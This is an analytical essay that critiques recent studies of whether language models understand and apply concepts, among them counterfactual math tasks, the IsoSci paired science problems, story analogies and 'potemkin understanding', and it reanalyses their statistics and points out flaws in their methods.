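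In the standard condition, the models answered ordinary MATH problems, with equal numbers from five levels of difficulty. For the counterfactual condition, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote some of these problems. It chose a mathematical rule each problem relied on, replaced it with an invented one, stated the new rule in the problem and wrote a new solution. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it applied the new rule correctly and did not use the old one. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.80% in the standard condition to 41.20% in the counterfactual condition, and the 3B model's fell from 64.20% to 36.00%.

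In one problem, the model has to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0 under the rule that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The numerator is then 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, got −2 for both, and answered 1.

Other examples are less convincing. One problem redefines average speed as time divided by distance and asks for the speed of a car that travels 120 km in two hours. The official answer is 1/60 km/h, but the unit should be hours per kilometre. The model answered 60 km/h, which Chen and colleagues treat as recitation. Another problem introduces a formula by which 12 has five divisors. The model answered six, the actual number (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12).

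Three PhD students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Those criteria did not cover whether Gemini's solutions were correct. Even so, a few bad problems could not produce drops of 28 and 34 points, and the models clearly had trouble following the new rules.

The cause of that trouble is less clear. Chen and colleagues did not include a comprehension check. They also report no counterfactual scores for the two models before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether this training made them more or less rigid. Only some of the standard problems were rewritten, so the two percentages are not based on the same set of problems. Chen and colleagues call one failure "definitive evidence" that the model matches patterns instead of reasoning, which is too strong a conclusion about a model that applied the new rules correctly 41% of the time.

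### Other explanations for the gap

Wu and colleagues conclude that models often rely on "narrow, non-transferable procedures for task-solving". They don't claim that the models only recite. Models that did better on the default tasks usually did better on the changed ones too, which suggests some of the skill transfers. But a gap between performance on the default and changed tasks could also come from unequal difficulty, lack of practice, interference from a habitual answer, or a conflict between the instruction and known facts.

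Unequal difficulty could plausibly explain why GPT-4 did worse on melodies outside C major. To name a note in D major, a model might first recall it in C major and then shift it, as musicians often do, so the task takes two steps instead of one. GPT-4 named the right note 64.3% of the time in C major. If it then shifted correctly 70% of the time, it would get 45% right, almost exactly its actual score in other keys. Wu and colleagues respond that relying on the usual key may itself be a sign of overfitting. Difficulty explains much less of the gap in addition. Base 8 has one digit fewer than base 9, yet GPT-4 scored 59 percentage points higher in base 8 when it answered without written steps.

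That difference suggests that performance depends on practice. But a lack of practice doesn't imply a lack of understanding, since someone who fully understands base 9 may still make slips because they don't know its sums by heart. The worked examples support this explanation. Sixteen sums are far too few to build a skill from nothing, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed to add in base 9.

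When Wu and colleagues lengthened the numbers from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, because a memorised answer is no harder to recall when the sum is longer. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised most of their sums. A well-practised method of adding column by column would explain the slower decline at least as well.

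If models answer from habit, their wrong answers should often be the right answers under the old rule. A model that says 27 + 62 is 89 in base 9 has probably fallen back on base 10, while one that says 101 has more likely made a calculation error. Wu and colleagues' tables report only accuracy, so we can't use them to tell these errors apart. Chen and colleagues' examples fit the prediction, but they are a few cases chosen as illustrations.

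The chess results don't fit well with the idea that models fall back on the usual rules. Each opening was legal from one starting position and illegal from the other, so a model that used the usual position should have scored far below 50%. GPT-4's 53.6% looks more like guessing. In the room task, relying on the usual directions may have hurt the stronger model more. PaLM-2 scored lower than GPT-4 with ordinary directions (84% against 98%) but much higher after the 180° turn (91% against 9%). Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models may have seen different conventions in training, or that larger models tend to rely more on what they learned in pretraining when a task contradicts it.

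If a model fails out of habit, it may represent the new rule well and still not use it. That is a failure of coherence, but it differs from lacking a general procedure, and a clearer prompt or a few examples may fix it.

Some changed rules, such as "all corgis are reptiles" or "12 has five divisors", contradict known facts. A changed premise in a causal story can do the same. Number bases, guitar tunings and the order of operations are conventions, so adopting different ones implies nothing false. Wu and colleagues told models to ignore common sense in their logic task, but the models didn't fully do so. Across 1,204 problems from the original dataset, they tended to do better when more of the premises were true and when the correct verdict matched the truth value they already assigned to the conclusion.

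For the logic test, Wu and colleagues chose 81 problems in which GPT-4 judged every premise true and its judgment of the conclusion matched the correct answer. It could therefore have solved the original versions without any deduction, by judging whether the conclusion was true. Its 98.8% score on the originals probably overstates its logical ability, and some of the 16-point drop on the altered versions comes from removing that shortcut.

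A small gap can also be misleading. Suppose a problem replaces "dogs" with "headphones" throughout. A model could change the word back, solve the familiar problem about dogs and put "headphones" in the answer, without reasoning from the strange premises. Similarly, a model could add base-9 numbers by converting them to base 10 and converting the sum back. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, it would convert them to 25 and 56, add those to get 81, and convert 81 to 100 in base 9. It would get the right answer and would clearly understand number bases, but its adding procedure would still work only in base 10.

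## Matched problems from different sciences

A model may get a chemistry problem wrong because it lacks the necessary formula or misapplies it. One way to distinguish these causes is to write a second problem that has the same solution steps but requires different knowledge. If the model can carry out the steps in physics but not in chemistry, it presumably lacks the chemistry knowledge. Problems matched this way are *isomorphic*, meaning they have the same form.

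Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, present 144 such pairs. Two problems form a pair if they meet four conditions:

- they come from different sciences (physics, chemistry, biology or earth science);
- they have the same type of structure;
- replacing each piece of knowledge in one solution with a counterpart, one for one, gives the other solution;
- the two solutions have no knowledge in common.

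"Knowledge" here means formulas, constants and named things. The last condition is unusual because it requires the principles to differ, so matched problems in IsoSci share only the sequence of steps. The isomorphic problems that physics-education researchers Lin and Singh gave students used the same physical principles and differed on the surface.

IsoSci has five types of structure, each taking three to five steps: recalling a formula and substituting numbers, converting through a chain of units, applying a conservation law, reasoning with proportions, and following a causal chain.

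### How models wrote and checked the pairs

The first problem in each pair is about physics, chemistry or biology and came from one of three existing science tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote partner problems in another science, which gave 429 candidate pairs. Claude, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 rated each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the logic matched, the knowledge was separate, the difficulty was equal and the problems were complete. A pair passed only if every rating was at least 3.5. Of the 217 that passed, Abdaljalil and colleagues kept 144, so that each combination of sciences had about the same number of pairs.

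Since Claude was judging its own work, the researchers recalculated the results without its ratings and report that one of the 144 pairs would have failed. That can't happen under the stated rule, because removing a judge can only make it easier for a pair to pass. Either the rule or the check must have differed from its description.

Two experts with PhD-level training also rated 50 candidates, half of which the models had accepted. The experts agreed on 42, and on those the models' acceptances were right 94% of the time. The reported figures imply that this 94% is 16 out of 17, and that all eight disagreements concerned pairs the models had accepted. So both experts endorsed only 16 of the 25 accepted pairs they rated, or 64%.

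### A gas and an acid

One published pair starts with 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 K in 49.2 litres, and asks for the pressure. The solver needs the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, and the constant R = 0.0821:

P = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 ≈ 1.0 atm.

Its partner asks for the pH of a weak acid with concentration C = 0.10 and dissociation constant K_a = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The formula is pH = −log √(K_a C), so

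pH = −log √(0.0000018) ≈ 2.87.

The two problems share the structure "recall formula, substitute values, compute", which also fits compound interest, the area of a circle and most other numerical homework problems. Their detailed procedures differ, since the gas problem needs some rearranging, multiplication and division, while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. The listed knowledge can't be replaced one for one either, because the gas problem has two items (the law and the constant) and the acid problem has one. A model that knows both formulas but is bad at logarithms would fail only the acid problem, and Abdaljalil and colleagues would attribute the failure to missing knowledge.

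Another pair matches better in procedure but fails the fourth condition. A liquid moves at 18 m/s where a pipe is 2 cm wide, so it moves at 18 × (2/3)² = 8 m/s where the pipe is 3 cm wide. A gas diffuses through a membrane at 0.12 units per square centimetre where the area is 4 cm², so the rate is 0.12 × 4/6 = 0.08 where the area is 6 cm². The pipe problem has an extra squaring step, but both solutions depend on the same idea, that a constant total flow spreads out over a larger area. This is likely to be a general difficulty, because problems with very similar solutions often have them for the same reason.

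A third pair has a more basic fault, because one of the printed answers is wrong. Both problems ask for the probability that a sample average falls within a given range, one for people's oxygen intake and the other for the concentration of salt solutions. Both need the same theorem, and the printed answer to both is 0.6247, which is correct only for oxygen intake. For the salt solutions, the standard error is 0.042/√36 = 0.007, the range runs from 2 standard errors below the mean to about 1.29 above it, and the probability is about 0.878. A model that solves both problems correctly would be marked wrong on the second, so if better reasoning helped it with both, its score would improve only on the first.

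### Counting one-sided gains

Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study what models gain from *reasoning modes*, in which a model writes out extended working before it answers. A *gain* is a problem that the reasoning version gets right and the standard version gets wrong. Let k_s be the number of pairs with a gain only on the original problem, k_t the number with a gain only on its partner, and k_b the number with a gain on both. The *knowledge-dependence ratio* is

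p_know = (k_s + k_t) / (k_s + k_t + k_b).

Across five comparisons of models, k_s was 41, k_t was 22 and k_b was 6, so

p_know = 63/69 ≈ 91.3%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 82.3% to 96.0%. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that a better procedure would help with both problems in a pair, whereas better recall of a chemistry formula would help only with the chemistry. They conclude that on short problems like these, reasoning modes mostly help models retrieve knowledge.

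The ratio needs a baseline, which the paper does not give. Suppose gains fall on problems at random, with probability g each, and a gain on one problem says nothing about its partner. A pair then has exactly one gain with probability 2g(1 − g) and at least one with probability g(2 − g), so

p_know = 2(1 − g) / (2 − g).

For g = 0.05 this is about 97%. Rare events seldom coincide, so nearly all gains will be one-sided whatever causes them. The actual gain rate was 5.2%, or 75 gains out of 5 × 288 = 1,440 chances, counting 63 one-sided gains once and six double gains twice. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each comparison.

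| Reasoning version and standard version | One-sided gains | Double gains | Double gains expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini** | 16 | 0 | 0.44 |
| **Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off** | 17 | 2 | 0.77 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off** | 8 | 0 | 0.11 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3** | 8 | 0 | 0.11 |
| **QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B** | 14 | 4 | 0.84 |
| **Total** | 63 | 6 | 2.27 |

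The observed 91.3% is therefore below the 97% that unrelated gains would produce, so it is no evidence that the gains came from knowledge. There were six double gains, which is more than expected, and six or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If anything, this suggests a shared procedure, but the evidence is weak because four of the six come from one comparison between two different models, and the problems in a pair may be similar in difficulty or format.

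Abdaljalil and colleagues call p_know an upper bound on knowledge dependence, because better reasoning may help only with the harder problem in a pair. If the standard version already solves the gas problem and reasoning corrects a logarithm error in the acid problem, the gain counts as knowledge-dependent. This must happen often, because Gemini got 62% of the problems right without reasoning. If its errors were independent, it would have failed both problems in only about 21 of the 144 pairs, and only in those pairs could reasoning have produced a gain on both.

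### Reasoning on and off

The cleanest comparisons use one model with its reasoning mode switched on and off. Qwen3-32B scored 37.2% with reasoning and 36.8% without, with 21 gains and 20 losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 61.8% with reasoning and 62.2% without, with eight gains and nine losses. When gains and losses are this close in number, many of the gains may be noise, but p_know excludes losses and treats every gain as meaningful.

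The switch may also have changed less than it seems. The prompt told the models to think step by step in both modes, and a manual check of 20 pairs of responses found final answers of similar length. It is unclear whether the switch did anything for Gemini. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* lists the feature only for the later 2.5 and 3 series, and the model's own page, *Gemini 2.0 Flash*, marks it as experimental.

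Missing responses are a further problem for Qwen. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that 23% of all calls to the models returned nothing usable, mostly in reasoning modes, where long answers hit a length limit. On IsoSci, however, Qwen gave no valid response to 88 of the 288 problems with reasoning on and 86 with it off. The paper describes these responses as excluded, but its accuracy figures still use all 288 problems, so it must have marked them wrong. Leaving them out raises Qwen's score from 37% to 54%. Abdaljalil and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the missing responses were on harder problems, but removing that many automatic zeros would produce it anyway. Their published count of missing responses also covers only six of the ten model versions, and the other four account for 26 of the 69 pairs with gains.

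Recalculating p_know with only valid responses lowered it from 95.3% to 94.4% for the three main comparisons, which rules out missing responses as the main reason for the high ratio. The recalculation doesn't affect the problem with the baseline.

### The strange case of o3-mini

OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning, scored 56.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the standard GPT-4o-mini scored 36.9%. On IsoSci, o3-mini scored lower, with 36.8% against GPT-4o-mini's 61.5%. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that the choice of test determines whether reasoning models look useful.

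Only 12 of o3-mini's IsoSci responses were missing, which could account for about four of those points. But its scores on the other tests are suspiciously low too. The paper reports 60.0% on the science and maths part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. OpenAI's *simple evals* lists 85.9% for all of MMLU and 74.9% for GPQA. The two sources roughly agree on GPT-4o-mini. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 82% to 85% for o3-mini on the science subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam.

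Something probably went wrong in running or scoring o3-mini. The fault may lie in the program that extracts the answers, which looks first for "Final Answer" in bold type and, if several other patterns fail, takes the last number in the response. A model that doesn't use bold could have many correct answers marked wrong, especially on questions with numbers. That would fit o3-mini's scores of 84.8% on MMLU's biology questions and 43.6% on its physics questions, though it is only a guess. Until somebody reruns the model, the 24.7-point deficit shouldn't count as a finding about reasoning.

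### Giving every model the same facts

Li and colleagues separated knowledge from reasoning more directly, by supplying the knowledge. They extracted the general facts that a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, had used in its written reasoning, and gave them to a weaker model before the question. In a check of 100 samples, none gave away the answer.

Giving Qwen2.5-7B the facts raised its GPQA score from 35.3% to 47.2%. Versions of the same model fine-tuned on written-out reasoning scored only 39.5% to 41.6% without the facts, so a lack of usable knowledge was a large part of the problem. With the facts, they scored 52.5% to 54.5%, five to seven points above the original model with the same facts. Reasoning training also seems to improve how a model uses its knowledge.

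Training on maths also seems to help a model retrieve knowledge it already has. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths alone and extracted facts from its reasoning about science questions. The original model scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given those facts, compared with 59.0% when given facts from its own reasoning. Yet it did about as well as the fine-tuned model in a separate quiz on such facts, so it already had the knowledge but had not retrieved it when needed.

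These results support Abdaljalil and colleagues' claim that reasoning helps retrieval, but conflict with their claim that it does nothing for the procedure. The results are limited because all the fine-tuned models were small. The experiment may also overstate the role of knowledge, since a well-chosen list of facts gives clues about how to solve the problem.

### Stories with the same causes

IsoSci presents problems one at a time, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognize that two problems are alike. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 18 sets of stories from a 1993 study by the psychologist Dedre Gentner and colleagues. Models were given a source story and selected which of two other stories was more analogous to it.

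In one source story, a teacher wants a raise. The principal raises his own salary and says there is no money for the teachers, so she burns down his office in revenge. The two possible matches are both about a sailor who wants time on land and a captain who announces that he is taking a vacation while the crew stays on board. In the correct match, the sailor blows up the captain's cabin because of the announcement. In the other, he tries to blow it up out of impatience before the captain announces anything. The people and events are almost the same in both, so the solver has to compare what caused what.

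People chose correctly 84.7% of the time. With 100 tries per set and the order of the stories balanced, Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.4%, Llama 3.1 8B 65.3%, GPT-4o 82.3%, and GPT-4o-mini 70.1%. All four models improved when they first wrote hints for themselves, and the best reached 91.5%. The hint printed in the paper already explains which story matches, so in the second step the models were probably just repeating a conclusion from the first. The improvement still suggests that writing out the causal comparison helps.

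One set of stories is worth 5.6 points, so the larger models scored about the same as people. But the models' errors generally weren't on the same stories as people's. Only one of eight correlations between models' and people's accuracy on individual sets was statistically significant, and with eight tests, one such result could easily be chance. Inani and colleagues also warn that these old, published stories may have been in the models' training data.

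A model can score well without comparing the causes. Inani and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then picked the story whose numbers were closest to the source's. This was right in 78% of the sets, although the two candidates usually scored almost the same. Lewis and Mitchell, whose letter puzzles appeared earlier, found that GPT-4 chose correctly 89% of the time when the right story came first and 61% when it came second, while the order made no difference to people. Rewording the correct story to look less like the source lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%.

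Analogies between stories from different domains are a harder test. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) describes earlier results in which models matched people when the analogous stories were also similar on the surface, but often did worse than chance when the stories came from different domains. Random guessing between two stories would score around 50%, so a model that scores lower must favor the wrong story, presumably because it shares more of the source's topic and wording. Such a model may still represent the causal structure, which *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports finding in models' middle layers, but surface similarity has more influence on its choice.

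## Explaining a concept and using it

A model can also state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it, as GPT-4 did when it repeated the rotated compass directions and still misplaced the objects. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) test for this failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. It then has to supply the last word of the third line of a poem whose other lines end in "out", "frost" and "lost". It chooses "soft", which sounds more like "frost" and "lost" than "out", the word it should rhyme with. When asked, it recognises that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

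Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a *potemkin*, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They argue that no person who gave that explanation would give those other two answers. If they are right, a question that shows that a person understands a concept may not show that a model does.

### Keystone questions

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. On this account, it still works because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

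The paper defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l the set that language models can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S that nobody can get entirely right without understanding the concept. In symbols,

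if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haiku. Some think a haiku follows a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, and others accept any three-line poem. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because both groups will accept it and only people who understand haiku will reject it. A model that accepts only 5-7-5 poems about nature will also reject the 5-8-5 poem, so it passes, but it will wrongly reject a haiku about a train. This model has *potemkin understanding*, meaning that it matches f\* on a whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

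Keystones are therefore a valid test for models if F_l = F_h or, more weakly, if models have no misunderstandings that people lack. If neither condition holds, an exam score still predicts how a model will do on more questions of the same kind, but it is no longer evidence about other uses of the concept.

### Thirty-two concepts and three tasks

To find out whether models have such misunderstandings, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each of seven models to define 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and 11 psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

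The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In the classification task, they decided whether a text was an example of the concept. In the generation task, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that contains dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed a text so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing words of a haiku.

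The *potemkin rate* is the rate of failure on these tasks when the model has defined the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The summary table in the published version prints 0.44 for classification, but this must be a mistake, because none of the seven models scored below 0.47.)

The figure of 0.55 for classification corresponds to an actual error rate of about 27%. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 the score for guessing. The doubled figure can be read as the share of answers a model has to guess, since a model that knows 45% of the answers and guesses the other 55% will get 27.5% wrong. But doubling makes the figures hard to compare across tasks, since models gave fewer wrong answers in classification than in either of the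 other tasks.

One critic complained that the scaling inflated the results, and halved all three columns to undo it. Halving is correct only for classification, as the table's caption indicates and the detailed results confirm. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL have a rate of 1.00 for generating game-theory examples, with a standard error of zero, so all their responses must have failed. If 1.00 were a doubled figure, half the responses would have succeeded, and the standard error could not be zero.

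Averaging the seven models' results within each field, with the doubling removed, gives these failure rates:

| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Literary techniques** | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| **Game theory** | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| **Psychological biases** | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising game-theory examples and worst at producing them. Extra conditions in the prompts probably explain much of this. One prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs, possibly with no repeated numbers, and with a specified number of *Pareto-optimal* outcomes, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still miscount. The literary prompts also had conditions unrelated to the concept, such as a ban on adverbs, so a good haiku containing an adverb presumably counted as a failure.

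The prompt for symmetric games could require that all the numbers in the table, for both players together, be unique, which is impossible. In a symmetric game, swapping the players' choices swaps their payoffs, so every number appears at least twice. This condition affects only one of the nine game-theory concepts, so it can't account for much of the 71%.

The overall editing figure also depends heavily on game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits. Weighting the three fields equally would lower the figure from 0.40 to about 0.35.

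### Is a definition enough?

The study's largest gap is its lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood these concepts would not make such mistakes, and they print examples. Some are convincing. For example, GPT-4o defined an uncle correctly, then wrongly identified an uncle and nephew in a family of two brothers, their mother, their sister and one brother's wife. But the researchers picked these examples to make their point. Many people who can define Pareto optimality would surely fail to build the payoff table described above, and people often fail to apply rules they know. Without human scores, nobody can tell how much of the 40% failure rate in generation is peculiar to models.

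Critics also object that students often recite definitions they don't understand. If so, a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding even in people, and a model that defines a concept but can't use it may resemble a student who has crammed for an exam. The published paper partly concedes this when it describes the evidence needed to establish understanding of haiku as an accurate definition plus "a few examples". The objection undermines the claim that these failures are unlike anything human, but a model that can define a concept and misapplies it has still failed to use what it knows, whether or not students do the same.

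The researchers tested a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. When a model met it, they counted the concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions about it correctly. Among models that did better than chance, the share of concepts counted as understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications. The researchers call this gain modest, although the share doubled. Requiring ten correct answers also makes the models look worse than they were. If errors were independent, a model that answered 85% of questions correctly would reach about 0.19, and one that answered 91% correctly would reach about 0.40.

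The material on psychological biases has drawn some ridicule because 40 of the texts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists hired through a freelancing site labelled the posts. Three of them judged each post for each bias, and the majority answer became the label. The paper doesn't report how often the three agreed, and whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion. Doubling the errors is also less appropriate here. The other two fields had five true and five false examples of each concept, but the Reddit posts might not split evenly, so a model that always answered "no" might do much better or worse than 50%. Still, the main result doesn't depend on these posts, since the classification figure falls only from 0.55 to about 0.49 without them.

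### Making an example and then judging it

A model that misapplies a concept might have a wrong but consistent idea of it, like the person who thinks haiku have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. Or it might have conflicting ideas, using one to write haiku and another to recognise them, in which case no single interpretation f describes the model. The difference matters for coherent representation because a model with a consistent misconception is like the "10 and 10" model in the pencils and chickens example, which may apply one faulty rule everywhere.

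Mancoridis and colleagues tried to separate the two with a simple procedure:

1. Ask a model for an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme like "time" and "mine"), or for something that is not an example.
2. In a fresh query, show the model its own output and ask whether it is an example.
3. Count how often the verdict conflicts with the original request, and double the result so that 1 again means chance.

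Nine models each produced five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, for a total of 2,880 outputs. Their *incoherence* scores ranged from 0.02 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o and averaged 0.22. These scores are double the rate at which the models contradicted themselves, which ranged from 1% to 32% and averaged 11%.

This test doesn't require an answer key, so it is easy to run on any concept. But it only measures whether the two steps agree, and each result has more than one possible cause. The table lists the possible causes of each result when the model was asked for a true example.

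| The model's example | Its later verdict | Score | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | Coherent | Sound understanding, or a lucky guess |
| Incorrect | Accepts it | Coherent | Consistent misconception, or a careless verdict |
| Incorrect | Rejects it | Incoherent | Conflicting ideas, or a slip in writing |
| Correct | Rejects it | Incoherent | Conflicting ideas, or a slip in judging |

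A low score could therefore reflect either a sound understanding or a consistent misconception, and a high score could reflect either conflicting ideas or poor performance at one of the two steps. For example, a model that has a single, correct idea of each concept and judges perfectly, but produces a faulty example one time in nine, will contradict itself in 11% of cases and score 0.22, which is the average. Such mistakes are particularly likely in haiku and sonnets, because language models process pieces of words and often miscount syllables.

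Adding an independent grader to check whether each example is correct would show which row of the table applies. Repeating each step several times would show whether an error was a slip. A model that writes bad haiku every time and rejects them every time has a correct standard that it doesn't use when writing, which is a failure of coherence as defined here. Separate internal mechanisms for writing and judging might produce this pattern, but the answers alone can't establish that.

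Slips are a less plausible explanation for the highest scores. On game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, so its verdicts matched its own examples slightly less than half the time. Yet in the main benchmark it met the conditions for seven of the nine game-theory concepts, the best result of any model. It also correctly classified about 79% of other people's examples. If its errors were independent, a model with those accuracies should have agreed with itself about 66% of the time. Nine responses are a very small sample, but something specific to the self-judging test seems to have made Claude do worse, perhaps the format of its examples or the requests for non-examples.

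Qwen2-VL had the opposite pattern. It failed on all nine game-theory concepts in the generation task but scored only 0.06 for incoherence in that field. It might have had consistent misconceptions, or it might have understood the concepts but failed to meet the extra conditions.

### An automated lower bound

A related procedure does not use the list of concepts. It starts from a question that a model has answered correctly on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. The model writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and produces a second version of each answer with a subtle error. It then grades the answers in fresh queries, where it should accept the originals and reject the altered versions.

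The average score was 0.62. The score is again twice the rate of unexpected verdicts, so about 31% of the verdicts differed from the expected ones. Claude 3.5 did best with 0.36, and Gemini 2.0 did worst with 0.86.

In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identifies second cousins. It then writes a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answers that they are third cousins. When the model grades this answer, it marks it wrong. The answer was right, since the two people share great-great-grandparents.

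Mancoridis and colleagues call the score a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the verdict must be wrong, and either error counts as misunderstanding. The score misses cases where the model accepts a wrong answer, so the true rate is at least as high as the score.

That argument holds for wrong answers and verdicts in general, but not every mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model might make an arithmetic slip, or write an ambiguous question with two defensible answers. The grader's instructions were also to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so it might reject a right answer for a loose explanation. The argument supports a lower bound of 31% rather than double that, because doubling corrects for guessing but doesn't add any observed mistakes.

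The procedure may also penalise leniency more than confusion. A grader that accepts every answer will judge every original correctly and miss every planted error, for a score of 1. Gemini 2.0 gave the expected verdict 57% of the time here, but about 95% of the time when judging its own examples of concepts. It may have accepted most of the altered answers, but we can't check because the paper gives one combined score for each model.

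### More coherent but not more accurate

Reasoning models gave less contradictory answers than standard models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 for incoherence, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini had far lower scores than GPT-4o. But the standard models varied widely. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.09, better than o1-mini's 0.16, and the very high scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 account for much of the difference between the two groups.

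The improvement did not carry over to the automated test, where o1-mini and o3-mini both scored 0.66, DeepSeek-R1 0.50, GPT-4o 0.46 and DeepSeek-V3 0.38. R1, the only reasoning model in the main benchmark, did slightly better than V3 at classification (0.47 against 0.57, where lower is better), about the same at generation, and worse at editing (0.52 against 0.36).

One likely reason is that a model judging its own examples also chooses them, so it can stick to textbook cases that are easy to write and recognise, while the benchmark uses cases chosen by people. A consistent misconception would also keep incoherence low without making any answer correct. The automated test may even get harder as models improve, since a better model can plant errors that are harder to find. This last explanation is only a guess, but having every model grade the same set of altered answers would test it.

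R1's classification results also depended on the field. It scored 0.18 in game theory, against V3's 0.47, but 0.82 on the psychological biases, against V3's 0.70. Written reasoning should help when a solver can check a payoff table step by step, but it is less obviously useful for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a bias, where the correct answer is the majority view of three psychologists. So reasoning may well have improved R1's use of some concepts, even though the average doesn't show it.

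### Knowledge that a reminder brings out

If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, a reminder should help. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested this with questions about what people in short stories know and what they will do. For example, a model may recognise that a shopper doesn't know the food in a sealed packet is mouldy, but still predict that the shopper will complain instead of paying.

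On the SimpleToM benchmark, the small model Llama-3.1-8B identified people's mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Adding brief training on a related, answered question raised it to 69.7%.

Llama almost always recognised the mental state, so the improvement suggests that it had the necessary information but often failed to apply it without a reminder. Even with the reminder, it got more than a third of the predictions wrong, so something else was missing too. Saxena and colleagues also found that the gap varied widely between benchmarks. On another benchmark, it never exceeded 8.5 points for any of the three models they tested, all of which were small.

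### Advice that people can act on

Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, looked for a similar gap in 15 models, including much newer ones than those in the potemkin study. They wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances prevent them from using rights they formally have. The requests only hint at those circumstances. In one, a girl begging in Tehran wants to send money to her family in Kabul, but "the mister" takes everything she gets. Several models recognized that somebody was exploiting her, but one of them suggested that she negotiate with him, and another suggested that she tell the transit police, who would be more likely to detain an undocumented child than to protect her.

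Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the 15 models, scored every response, including its own, from 1 to 5 on several scales. *Comprehension* measures whether the response shows an understanding of the person's situation, and *Capability* measures whether the person could do what it recommends. Every model scored lower on Capability than on Comprehension, by an average of 0.81 points, or 24%. The drop was 5% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol (from 4.41 to 4.17), 12% to 13% for the next three models, and 28% to 37% for the four weakest. The gap between understanding a situation and working out what it allows is therefore small in the best model tested, though not in most of the others.

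These percentages are not comparable with potemkin rates because they come from graded scores rather than right and wrong answers. Both scores also describe the same response, so a low Capability score doesn't mean that the model contradicted itself. Part of the average drop could reflect stricter marking, since the two scales have different rules. For example, a response must respect at least two of the person's constraints to get a 3 for Capability, but Comprehension has no such requirement. The comparison between models is more reliable because Iranmanesh and colleagues applied the same rules to all of them, although Gemini 3.5 Flash may have marked its own responses too generously.

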